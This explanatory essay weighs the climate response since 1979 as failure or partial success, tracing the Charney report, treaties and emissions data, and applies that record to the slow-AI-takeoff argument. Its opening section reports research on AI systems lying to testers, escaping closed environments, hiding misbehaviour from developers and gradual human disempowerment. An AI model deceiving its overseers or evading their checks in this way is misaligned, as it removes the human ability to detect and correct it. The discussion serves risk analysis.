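# The Response to Climate Warnings since 1979: Failure or Partial Success, and Which Reading Bears on Slow AI Takeoff

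## The two readings and the argument about AI that uses them

Climate change is the warming of the planet by greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide (CO2) from coal, oil and gas. Scientists studied the idea long before governments took it up, but 1979 is a sensible start date for the official warnings. That year, the first World Climate Conference met, and a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney told the White House to expect significant warming if CO2 kept rising.

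Forty-seven years later, some people take what followed as proof that societies waste warnings, while others take it as proof that societies do eventually act, though late and untidily. This disagreement matters for climate policy, and it has also spread into the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think future AI systems could do catastrophic and permanent harm, and they disagree about whether there would be enough time to prevent it if such systems arrived gradually. Climate change is an obvious precedent because its danger built up slowly and visibly.

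### The slow-takeoff argument

In this debate, "takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out two different definitions of a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades to centuries, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The comparison with climate needs only a looser sense, in which capabilities grow over years, with visible intermediate stages, rather than in a sudden jump.

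Many people find slow takeoff reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the simplest version of the claim, that without a fast takeoff society has time to observe, debate and respond. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* divides this advantage into three parts. People can learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious, but Krakovna doubts that institutions would use any of these opportunities.

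The slow-takeoff argument is the reply to this reassurance, and it runs as follows.

1. Gradual development gives warning, because weaker systems fail in visible ways before stronger ones exist.
2. Competition and inertia delay correction, even after the warnings are clear.
3. Some mistakes with advanced AI are irreversible.
4. Therefore gradual development does not by itself make society safe.

Climate change is evidence for premise 2. It has little bearing on premise 1, which both sides largely accept, or on premise 3, which depends on what AI systems can do. The conclusion follows only if the delay is long enough for society to make one of the irreversible mistakes, so evidence of some delay is not enough to establish it.

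Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the fullest statement of the premises. It uses "warning shots" to mean early, containable failures, such as a system that lies to its testers or breaks out of a closed environment. Carlsmith expects warning shots but thinks relying on them is overoptimistic, for three reasons. First, people may recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. Second, more capable systems may get better at predicting which misbehaviour their developers would catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Third, some developers may press ahead regardless, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or because they want the profit and power more. Carlsmith cites climate to illustrate the third reason, as a case where early warnings were not enough. The second reason has no climate counterpart, because measuring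 CO2 does not change how it behaves.

The third reason rests on a standard economic argument. A company that releases a risky system keeps the gains, while everyone shares the possible harm, just as a power station keeps the income from its electricity while everyone bears the warming. Rivalry makes this worse, because a competitor can get ahead while a company spends time on safety. But Carlsmith also raises an objection. Drug companies compete hard to be first too, yet this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have raised minimum standards. Whether AI will be more like pharmaceuticals or coal is an empirical question.

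Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop premises 2 and 3 furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, firms, states and individuals hand over work and decisions to AI because each handover makes sense on its own, and human influence over the economy, culture and government gradually declines. This can happen without anyone building a machine that rebels. They think recovery could become impossible because the same process may weaken the institutions that would normally correct it.

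Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people throughout the history of technology have organised, resisted and changed its course. This objection challenges premise 2 directly, and it makes the climate record evidence about that premise as well as an illustration. If the response to climate change largely failed, corrective forces are weaker than Jedlička supposes. If it partly succeeded, it is an example of the kind of reaction he says the scenarios leave out.

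### The two readings

On the failure reading, governments knew enough in 1979 to act and then did too little for decades. Fossil fuel emissions grew by 0.9% a year over the past decade and reached a record in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly count by an international team of researchers, reported in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). The team expects a fall of 0.4% in 2026, but part of that comes from the oil shock of the Iran war. Similar dips in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009 also came with economic or political disruption, as Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) notes, and emissions rose again each time. The planet has now warmed by roughly 1.4°C. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the chance of staying at or close to 1.5°C was gone, and it blamed "decades of insufficient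 mitigation action", as quoted in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Someone who holds this view can accept that solar panels are now cheap and still call the response a failure, because warming depends on how much greenhouse gas is emitted, and emissions kept growing for most of the period since 1979.

On the partial-success reading, nobody in 1979 had an affordable substitute for fossil fuels, and the response created one. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when Steve Newman wrote *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay that treats the climate effort as a hard-won model for AI safety. Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) carries a statement by the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré that 35 countries have cut emissions while their economies grew,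 twice as many as a decade earlier. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now cover two thirds of the growth in world energy demand, according to Gulf News. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that projections of warming by 2100 have fallen from about 4°C to under 3°C, and that UNEP has credited the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, with a key role in the fall. On this reading, the fair comparison is with a world in which nobody had tried, because rebuilding every country's energy supply against the wishes of some of the world's richest industries was always going to take more than ten years.

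The two readings contradict each other less than they seem to. Le Quéré's count of 35 countries supports the hopeful reading, but she said in the same statement that progress was "much too fragile" to bring global emissions down. The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to look at and what to compare it with.

### Emissions and warming

The most important physical fact is that warming follows cumulative emissions, meaning all the CO2 that people have ever released and not the amount released this year. IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), from the UN body that assesses climate science, describes the relation as nearly linear. The best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, as Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* restates the finding. As a rule of thumb:

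warming from CO2 (in °C) ≈ 0.45 × cumulative CO2 (in thousands of billions of tonnes)

At about 43 billion tonnes a year, close to the present rate, emissions add a little under 0.02°C of warming each year, or about 1°C over fifty years. If emissions dropped by half overnight and stayed there, warming would continue at half the rate, adding about half a degree over the same period. Mail & Guardian reports UNEP's calculation that five more years at the current rate would release about 200 billion tonnes and raise the eventual peak in warming by around 0.1°C.

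CO2 is therefore warming the planet fastest when emissions peak, which newspapers tend to greet as a turning point. For the warming to stop, emissions have to reach net zero, the point at which lasting removals of CO2 from the air balance whatever people still emit. The best estimate is that temperatures then roughly level off, according to SRM360's *CO2 emissions drive warming*. Holding warming to a fixed level also takes strong cuts in the other greenhouse gases, according to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), an account of the meeting that approved the IPCC's findings.

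A late response can prevent further warming without reversing the warming that the delay has already caused, because much of the CO2 emitted in 1985 is still in the air. Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C after passing it would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere over this century and storing it permanently, according to UNEP figures reported in Mail & Guardian. That is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 level, and UNEP is unsure that anyone can do it at such a scale.

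"Emissions" has at least three meanings, and careless writers on both sides switch between them. Fossil CO2 comes from coal, oil and gas, and from a few industrial processes such as cement-making. Total CO2 adds the effects of land use, mainly deforestation. The broadest measure also includes methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases. Because a tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of CO2, statisticians convert each gas into the amount of CO2 that would have a comparable effect over a set period, usually a century, and call the result CO2-equivalent. The rule about cumulative emissions holds for CO2 but does not apply neatly to methane, most of which breaks down within a couple of decades.

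The figures below come from the Global Carbon Budget, as reported in Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* (2026) and Financial Express, and from UNEP's estimate for all greenhouse gases.

| Measure | 2025, billion tonnes | 2026 projection, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Total CO2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| All greenhouse gases (CO2-equivalent) | 58.4 | – |

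A headline could correctly say that emissions are falling or rising in 2026, depending on whether it means fossil CO2 or total CO2. The researchers expect land-use emissions to jump by about 17%, partly because of peat fires and forest damage in a dry year in southeast Asia, which would more than offset the fall in fossil emissions. In 2025, fossil emissions rose and land-use emissions fell. UNEP's total for all gases was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than the year before, a difference far too small to show whether global emissions are trending up or down.

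### Three yardsticks

Even people who agree on every number can disagree about the verdict, because "failure" and "success" are comparisons. At least three are in use.

The simplest yardstick compares the outcome with the stated target. In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and anyone can check whether warming stays within those limits. But governments choose their own targets, so one that promises a lot may score worse than one that promises little, even if it does more.

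A second yardstick compares the outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the response. This is the natural way to judge whether the effort achieved anything. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, often with a baseline scenario, a modelled future that assumes no further climate policy. The answer therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is.

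The third compares the outcome with the best feasible response, which requires judging what the technology, money and politics of the time would have allowed. UNEP has made a similar estimate for the years ahead, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). On its lowest path, warming still peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, compared with 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and emissions must fall 6% a year until 2035. But this estimate starts from 2026, and working out what was feasible in 1979 is much harder.

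An invented case shows the difference. A town learns that its wells are draining the groundwater beneath it. The council promises that the water level will fall no more than 2 metres over thirty years. Engineers estimate that it will fall 10 metres if the town does nothing and 3 metres if the town does everything it can afford. Thirty years later, the level has fallen 6 metres.

The town has failed against its target, because the water has fallen three times as far as the town promised to allow. It has succeeded against the counterfactual, since it saved 4 metres of water. It has done a middling job against the best feasible response, saving 57% of the 7 metres it could have saved.

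Now suppose that the engineers had been too pessimistic, and that the level would have fallen by only 7 metres with no action at all. The town then saved 1 metre out of a possible 4, and its score drops from 57% to 25% even though the actual water level is the same. Much of the argument over climate policy is about this kind of baseline error. If the baseline scenario is too high, the response is credited with preventing emissions that were never going to happen.

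Or suppose the ground collapses permanently once the water has fallen by 5 metres. The town then loses its water supply even though it saved 4 metres. The slow-takeoff argument is about dangers with thresholds like this, so doing better than the counterfactual would not be enough to refute it. Missing a target would not be enough to prove it either, because the council's 2-metre target was unrelated to the depth at which the ground collapses.

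The evidence on climate ranges from the historical record and emissions data, which people can check directly, through policy evaluations and cost studies, to estimates of future warming and the effects of delay, which people can only model.

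## The historical record, 1979 to 2015

### The Charney report

In July 1979, nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to judge whether the computer models that predicted global warming were reliable. The White House science office had put the question to the National Academy of Sciences, and Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, chaired the group. Bert Bolin of Stockholm, who later became the first chairman of the IPCC, was the only member who worked outside the United States. *The Charney Report* (Nicholls, 2019) describes the group's 22-page report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues), as the first comprehensive assessment of climate change caused by CO2.

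The number that made it famous is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of CO2 in the air doubled. The group estimated it in two ways, starting with simple physics:

warming (°C) = extra heating (watts per square metre) ÷ feedback parameter

The feedback parameter is the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms. Doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts per square metre. If nothing changes except the temperature, the parameter is also about 4, and the planet warms by 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and this cuts the parameter to about 2 and raises the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, which lowers the parameter to about 1.7 and brings the warming to 2.4°C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

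The group relied more on the second method, comparing five runs of three-dimensional climate models. Three runs came from Syukuro Manabe's team at a US government laboratory and two from James Hansen's team at NASA. The results ranged from about 2°C to 3.9°C. Charney's group thought that Manabe's models understated some feedbacks and Hansen's overstated them, so it took 2°C from Manabe's runs as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's runs as an upper bound. It then allowed another 0.5°C of error at the bottom and 1°C at the top, mainly because nobody could model clouds well. That produced the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value. The scientists called their bounds "at best informed guesses", and only one of the five model runs had appeared in print.

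The guess of 3°C was very good. Rahmstorf (2015) described it as well confirmed, and in 2021 the IPCC also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Narrowing the range took a long time, and the IPCC was still using 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. A government that wanted a more precise figure before acting would have waited about forty years.

Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy board that oversaw the study, warned in his foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." This was because Charney and colleagues thought that deep water might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, in which case people would notice little until a large change was already unavoidable. So the absence of visible warming in 1979 was weak evidence that the problem was small.

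The report was deliberately narrow. Suomi's board had asked how well scientists could project the climate if CO2 rose on a known schedule, and the group said it was not competent to predict what human society would do. The report therefore proposed no policies, estimated no costs and set no deadline for action. It also could not predict how the climate would change in particular regions.

The only dates in it are conditional. CO2 would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2%. If fuel use stayed at the 1979 level, CO2 would not double until well into the twenty-second century. Fossil CO2 emissions actually grew by a little under 2% a year between 1979 and 2015, so the world avoided the fastest of these paths. Climate policy can explain at most part of this, because growth had already slowed before the group met.

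### Warnings and responses

The warning reached the policymakers it was meant for. Barbat (1979) wrote in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* that a report on CO2 had gone to the president's adviser and that the issue had moved a step closer to US energy policy. In 1980, Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which subsidised synthetic fuels, including fuels from coal, and commissioned another CO2 study from the Academy.

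The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) accepted much the same physics as the 1979 Charney report, and its chapter on the effects of CO2, by the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, reprinted excerpts from that report. *Changing Climate* also gave the US government new advice. Its committee, which included economists as well as climate scientists, recommended more research and saw no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels.

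The politics changed in the summer of 1988. On 23 June, during a heatwave, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the world was warming for reasons other than natural variation. A few days later, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global CO2 emissions by 2005. This was the first prominent numerical target, but the conference could not commit any government to it. Governments set up the IPCC in the same year.

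In November 1989, ministers from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to consider freezing emissions by 2000. The US, supported by Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, refused a binding commitment, and the meeting ended without one. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. In 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which all later climate negotiations have taken place. It required developed countries to take the lead and gave them a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

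The split between developed and developing countries became the main dispute of the next two decades. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy. Five months later, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on such a treaty, with binding targets only for developed countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

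The senators had a point about where emissions were heading. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) attributes about half of the CO2 released between 1990 and 2018 to developing countries. But those countries held around four fifths of the world's people, and their emissions per person were less than a quarter of those in developed countries. Their governments could reasonably ask why they should accept limits before rich countries had shown they would keep to their own.

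The Copenhagen conference of 2009 was supposed to produce Kyoto's successor, but it ended with a short political accord that recognised a 2°C limit and invited countries to submit their own pledges. The Paris Agreement of 2015 put this method into a treaty. Every country, rich or poor, writes its own emissions pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Stoddard and colleagues see this as a clear weakening of developed countries' obligations. The change was also needed to get every country to join, including the United States, where the president could join without a Senate vote because the pledges were not binding.

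| Agreement or proposal | Target | What emissions then did |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 1988 | Global CO2 20% below the 1988 level by 2005 | About a third above the 1988 level in 2005 |
| Noordwijk, 1989 | Freeze by 2000 (no binding agreement) | Global fossil CO2 roughly 12% higher in 2000 than in 1990 |
| UN convention, 1992 | Developed countries back to 1990 levels by 2000 | Slightly lower for the group, because ex-communist economies had collapsed; roughly 15% higher in the United States |
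| Kyoto, 1997 | Developed countries about 5% below 1990 on average over 2008–2012 | Full legal compliance by participants; global fossil CO2 about half as high again in 2012 as in 1990 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Warming below 2°C, through voluntary pledges | A jump of about 5% in 2010, after the financial crisis |
| Paris, 2015 | Warming well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | Growth of 0.9% a year over the past decade, to a record in 2025 |

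Kyoto is the exception in this table because the countries that stayed in the treaty met their legal obligations, yet global emissions rose faster than before, mostly in countries that had no target. The table can't show how much the treaty itself lowered any country's emissions. The Paris row is also incomplete as a verdict, because projections of future warming have fallen since 2015.

After 1988, governments were fairly quick to respond to a warning with an agreement. The convention came two years after the IPCC's first assessment, and Kyoto came two years after its second. The long delay was between agreeing on a target and cutting emissions, which had still not happened globally by 2015. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether the response is measured by treaties or by global emissions.

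### Was a treaty close in 1989?

The best-known account of the early years is by the novelist and journalist Nathaniel Rich. It filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2018 and became a book, *Losing Earth* (Rich, 2019). Rich follows Hansen and the environmental lobbyist Rafe Pomerance from 1979 to the 1989 Noordwijk conference, and argues that the world had an excellent chance to stop climate change in that decade. In a passage quoted by the history site Bunk, he claims that the major powers came "within several signatures" of endorsing a binding framework to reduce emissions.

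Rich bases part of this on the state of the science, but he exaggerates when he writes that "nearly everything we understand about global warming was understood in 1979" (quoted in the Sierra Club's *Why We Didn't Act on Climate When We Had the Chance*). Charney's group had the right figure for the eventual warming, but it did not know how long the oceans would delay it, could not forecast regional effects, and considered clouds one of the weakest parts of the models. A minister in 1979 could have learned that serious warming was probable, but not much about when or where it would happen.

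The claim about the treaty has drawn harsher criticism. According to the review excerpted by Bunk, the world never came near breaking with fossil fuels. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff whom Rich describes as working against an agreement, told Rich that a strict global deal "couldn't have happened" because countries had competing interests. Sununu has an obvious motive for saying so, but Rebecca Leber, in Mother Jones' *The Times Fails to Name and Shame Climate Villains* (2018), partly agrees, reasoning that cutting emissions would not still be so hard if one country's leadership were enough. She also faults Rich for not considering whether a strong early treaty could have changed how China and India went on to use fossil fuels. Her model for such a treaty is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

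Later events offer a partial test of how much a signature at Noordwijk would have achieved. Governments there refused to commit to a freeze on emissions by 2000, but in 1992 they adopted nearly the same target for developed countries in a non-binding form. The United States joined that treaty and missed the target by a wide margin. Rich's defenders can reply that a binding promise would have been harder to ignore, and they may be right, but a binding treaty would have needed two thirds of the Senate, and in 1997 no senator voted for the kind of treaty that Kyoto became. The Senate of 1989 may have been friendlier, since the issue was much less partisan then. Even so, a signature at Noordwijk looks like only the first of several difficult steps.

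The other dispute is about blame. Rich concludes that the facts were known and that nothing stood in the way "except ourselves", as quoted in Jacobin's *How Not to Talk About Climate Change* (2018). Most of his critics object more to this conclusion than to his history. Aronoff (2018), in *What the 'New York Times' Climate Blockbuster Missed*, argues that he presents American failures as global ones. Klein (2018) blames bad timing, arguing that governments turned to the problem just as free-market politics was triumphing, which made companies much harder to regulate. An essay on a Swarthmore College blog, *On Contradictions in Nathaniel Rich's "Losing Earth"*, argues that Rich's own evidence contradicts his conclusion about human beings in general.

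The critics have the stronger argument. Human nature was the same in every delegation at Noordwijk, so it cannot explain why most were willing to accept a freeze and a few were not. Nor can it explain why governments dealt with ozone in 1987 but failed to deal with carbon in 1989. A more modest version of Rich's idea is defensible. The journalist Emily Atkin, in a passage quoted by RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, accepts that people are reluctant to give up much for the distant future, and adds that opponents of climate policy knew this and exploited it.

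The archives show that scientists gave the White House a sound estimate in 1979, that US officials blocked a binding commitment ten years later, and how individual senators voted. But they have gaps, and a writer can choose from them selectively. Rich told Common Edge that almost nothing had been written about the Noordwijk meeting before him except a couple of obscure academic papers. The archives can't show whether the Senate would have approved a treaty signed there, whether the signatories would have kept to it, or how much lower emissions would be today. Rich's "excellent chance" and Sununu's "couldn't have happened" are both claims about a counterfactual that no document from 1989 can confirm.

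### Why emissions kept rising

A single lost vote cannot explain a trend that continued for three more decades. Stoddard and colleagues tried to explain the whole trend. The lead authors chose nine possible explanations, from the design of the negotiations to people's ideas of a good life, and for each one recruited two experts to review the literature.

Several of the explanations are about the talks themselves. Nearly 200 countries have to agree by consensus, so small groups can hold up the rest, and agreements are pulled towards whatever the most reluctant will accept. Rich countries repeatedly failed to deliver the money they had promised to poorer ones, which bred mistrust and gave developing countries little reason to act. Countries that export fossil fuels stalled the talks. The authors think the design of the treaties mattered less than deliberate political strategy, unequal power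 and a lack of leadership, and they say the United States did the most to undermine action.

According to FSG Work in Progress' *Losing Earth* (2019), from at least 1989 fossil fuel companies and allied think tanks also ran organised campaigns to discredit the science and delay climate policy, a history that Rich's book covers too.

Other causes lie outside the climate negotiations. Power stations, roads and suburbs last for decades and lock in the fuel use they were built for. People form daily habits around them, so that driving to work or owning a freezer comes to feel necessary. Governments compete for oil and gas and maintain armed forces that burn a great deal of both. If the US military were a country, it would rank 55th in the world for greenhouse gas emissions. Economic models also made slow cuts look acceptable, because they were built on the assumption that future technology would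 remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air.

The incentives are also badly aligned, because the people who emit the most are often the least exposed to the damage. The richest 10% of people may account for as much as half of the emissions since 1990.

Stoddard and colleagues conclude that power is the common thread in all nine explanations. That may be right, but their method weakens the finding. The lead authors deliberately favoured contributors who were good at criticising orthodox views, and the article's idea of power is broad enough to cover military force, economic modelling and the way people imagine the future. They don't weight the nine causes, so a reader can't tell which one's removal would have made the largest difference. Because they set out to explain a failure, they had less reason to ask what emissions would have been without any response. They do credit the negotiations with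 spreading awareness, setting up emissions reporting systems and prompting a wave of national climate laws.

Still, most of the causes they describe are kinds of competition or inertia, the two forces in premise 2 of the slow-takeoff argument, so the historical record supports the argument on that point. The length of the delay is less clear, because it depends on the starting date chosen.

### When did the warning become actionable?

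A warning is actionable once it would justify costly action by a reasonable government. There are at least four candidates for the year when warnings about climate change became actionable.

The earliest candidate date is 1979, when Charney's group made its estimate. Scientists had raised the issue before then, including President Johnson's advisers in the 1960s, but Rahmstorf notes that the advisers could not say how much warming to expect. The case against 1979 is that the estimate came from one panel in one country, relied largely on unpublished model runs, and predicted a warming that nobody had yet detected.

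In 1988, Hansen told Congress that the warming had been measurable for some time, though many of his colleagues thought he was too sure of its cause. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments had created to advise them, published its first assessment. The assessment projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but stated that the warming observed so far could still be natural. The second assessment, in 1995, dropped most of that reservation and concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

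| Starting year | Years to the 1992 convention | Years to Kyoto | Years to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 13 | 18 | 36 |
| 1988 | 4 | 9 | 27 |
| 1990 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 1995 | Already in force | 2 | 20 |

How slow the response to climate warnings looks depends in large part on which dates one chooses, even when the dates are correct. Someone who counts from 1979 to the Paris Agreement in 2015 can speak of 36 wasted years, while someone who counts from 1995 to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 can say that governments needed only two.

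The sensible starting year depends on the action. Funding solar research or setting efficiency standards for cars would have cost little in 1979, and would have saved some fuel even if the models had turned out to be wrong. A binding global limit on fossil fuels was a much bigger request, and it is hard to fault governments for wanting an international assessment first, so 1990 seems the fairest date for a treaty. Waiting until 1995 for proof that people were already changing the climate would have ignored the earlier point that the oceans would delay such proof.

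Governments' record is poor even if we judge them only from 1990, which is a generous start date. Stoddard and colleagues report that people released 804 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in the 240 years up to 1990 and 872 billion in the three decades that followed. So more than half of the fossil CO2 emitted by 2019 came after governments had received the IPCC's first assessment.

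## Emissions data: the global total and national peaks

### How researchers count emissions

The figure of 872 billion tonnes, like every emissions total, is a calculation and not a measurement. Most of the world's chimneys and exhaust pipes have no meter on them, so researchers work from energy statistics. They take the amount of each fuel that a country burned and convert it:

CO2 = fuel burned × share of carbon in the fuel × 3.67

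The last number converts the mass of carbon to the mass of CO2, which is 3.67 times as heavy because burning adds two oxygen atoms to each carbon atom. A tonne of coal that is 65% carbon produces about 2.4 tonnes of CO2. The researchers then add emissions from cement production, because heating limestone to make cement also gives off CO2.

This works well for fossil fuels because companies sell them and governments tax them, and both keep records. The usual margin of error is about 5%, or a little under 2 billion tonnes a year worldwide.

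Emissions from land use are much harder to estimate, because nobody sells or taxes the carbon in a forest. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses "bookkeeping" models. These take the area that people cleared each year, assign a stock of carbon to each hectare, count its release over time as the wood burns or rots, and subtract what regrowing forests take up. Both the areas and the carbon stocks are uncertain, so the margin of error is about 2.6 billion tonnes a year, half of the estimated total.

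An error in the level of emissions need not be an error in the trend. If a country overstates the carbon in its coal by 3% every year, its growth rate is still right even though its total is wrong. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, mainly because old concrete now appears to reabsorb less CO2 than previously assumed. That correction is about twice as large as the fall expected in 2026, but it hardly changed the trend because it raised earlier years as well.

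Estimates of emissions growth for a single year are still uncertain, and there are at least three for 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the rise at about 0.4%, according to Electrek's *IEA solar overtakes all energy sources* (2026). Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated 0.7% in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*. The Global Carbon Budget now puts it at 1.2%, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). Some of the spread comes from coverage, since the IEA counts only emissions from energy. Even so, the estimates differ by up to 0.8 percentage points, so a change of a few tenths of a percent is weak evidence of a turning point.

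### The global total since 1979

Over decades, the trend is far larger than any of these errors. The table gives rounded figures for fossil CO2.

| Year | Fossil CO2, billion tonnes | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | about 20 | – |
| 1990 | about 23 | 1.3% |
| 2000 | about 25.5 | 1% |
| 2010 | about 33.5 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 38.4 | 0.9% |

Emissions have nearly doubled since the Charney report and are about two thirds higher than when the IPCC published its first assessment. This increase is larger than any plausible error in the inventories, and it is the best single piece of evidence for reading the response as a failure.

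The last column is more encouraging, with growth now about a third of its peak rate in the 2000s, when China was industrialising. *Key Targets 2025* (2025), from the Global Carbon Project team behind the Global Carbon Budget, credits climate policy, new technology, renewables and the switch from coal to gas. An emissions inventory can't show how much each contributed, and some of the slowdown would have come anyway once China's building boom cooled.

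Total CO2 emissions have been closer to flat. Carbon Brief reports that they grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Land-use emissions fell by about 21% between the two decades, which offset much of the growth in fossil emissions. The claim that total CO2 has almost levelled off therefore depends heavily on the land-use figures, which are the least reliable ones here. It may well be true, but it deserves less confidence than the fossil series.

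Global emissions of all greenhouse gases fell slightly in 2025, to 58.4 billion tonnes, according to UNEP. The fall is not very reassuring, because it came from wildfires releasing less, while fossil fuel emissions rose slightly (Hindustan Times, 2026).

### The dip of 2026

The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026. This would be the first fall since the pandemic, but it may not mean that emissions have peaked.

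The projected fall may turn out to be a rise, since the project's range runs from a drop of 1.5% to an increase of 0.6%. The record of 43.3 billion tonnes expected for total CO2 is no more certain, because it depends on a bad year for peat fires and on land-use emissions, which have the widest margin of error in the budget. Carbon Brief calculates that the total would have slipped to about 42.6 billion tonnes if land-use emissions had stayed at the 2025 level.

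The war is a bigger problem. The Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied gas, closed on 28 February 2026, according to the OECD's *Shipping disruptions and maritime CO2 emissions* (2026). Petrol and diesel prices rose by between 10% and 50% in the United States, China and the European Union, according to MeteoWeb's *Clima, il calo delle emissioni globali è un’illusione* (2026), so people bought less fuel.

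The breakdown by fuel, which Business Today gives, shows how much this mattered.

| Fuel | Change in 2026 | Emissions in 2026, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | +0.57% | 15.81 |
| Oil | −1.89% | 12.59 |
| Natural gas | −0.34% | 8.06 |

Oil emissions fell by about 0.25 billion tonnes, while total fossil emissions fell by only about 0.15 billion. If oil emissions had stayed level, the world total would have risen.

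There is decent evidence that the oil shock caused the drop in oil emissions. Glen Peters of the Global Carbon Project said in *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (Boston 25 News, 2026) that a structural decline would look like a slow rise to a peak and a slow descent, whereas oil emissions were climbing and then suddenly dropped. He called it "a little bit of good news, but for the wrong reasons." India and Japan fix the price of road fuel, so drivers there did not face the higher price, and CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that the crisis did not reduce road-transport emissions in either country. In China, by contrast, oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter, and by 16% in transport, according to *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026).

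Members of the project describe the war's share differently. Peters attributes the fall largely to the war. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the budget, told We Demain that the war accounts for about half of the fall and the long-term growth of renewables for the rest. Judith Hauck, another co-author, told Live Science (*Iran war helps fuel global drop in fossil fuel emissions*, 2026) that rising energy demand alone would have added about 0.8 billion tonnes in 2026. New solar, wind and electric vehicles offset about 0.5 billion of that. This would have left a rise of 0.3 billion, but the budget shows a fall of 0.15 billion, so something else must have removed about 0.45 billion. The oil shock is the obvious candidate, perhaps with some help from the weather.

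By those figures, the war and clean energy contributed nearly equally to the fall in emissions, and emissions would have risen if either had been absent. Only clean energy's contribution is likely to last. Corinne Le Quéré expects a rebound "when the oil tensions go away", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

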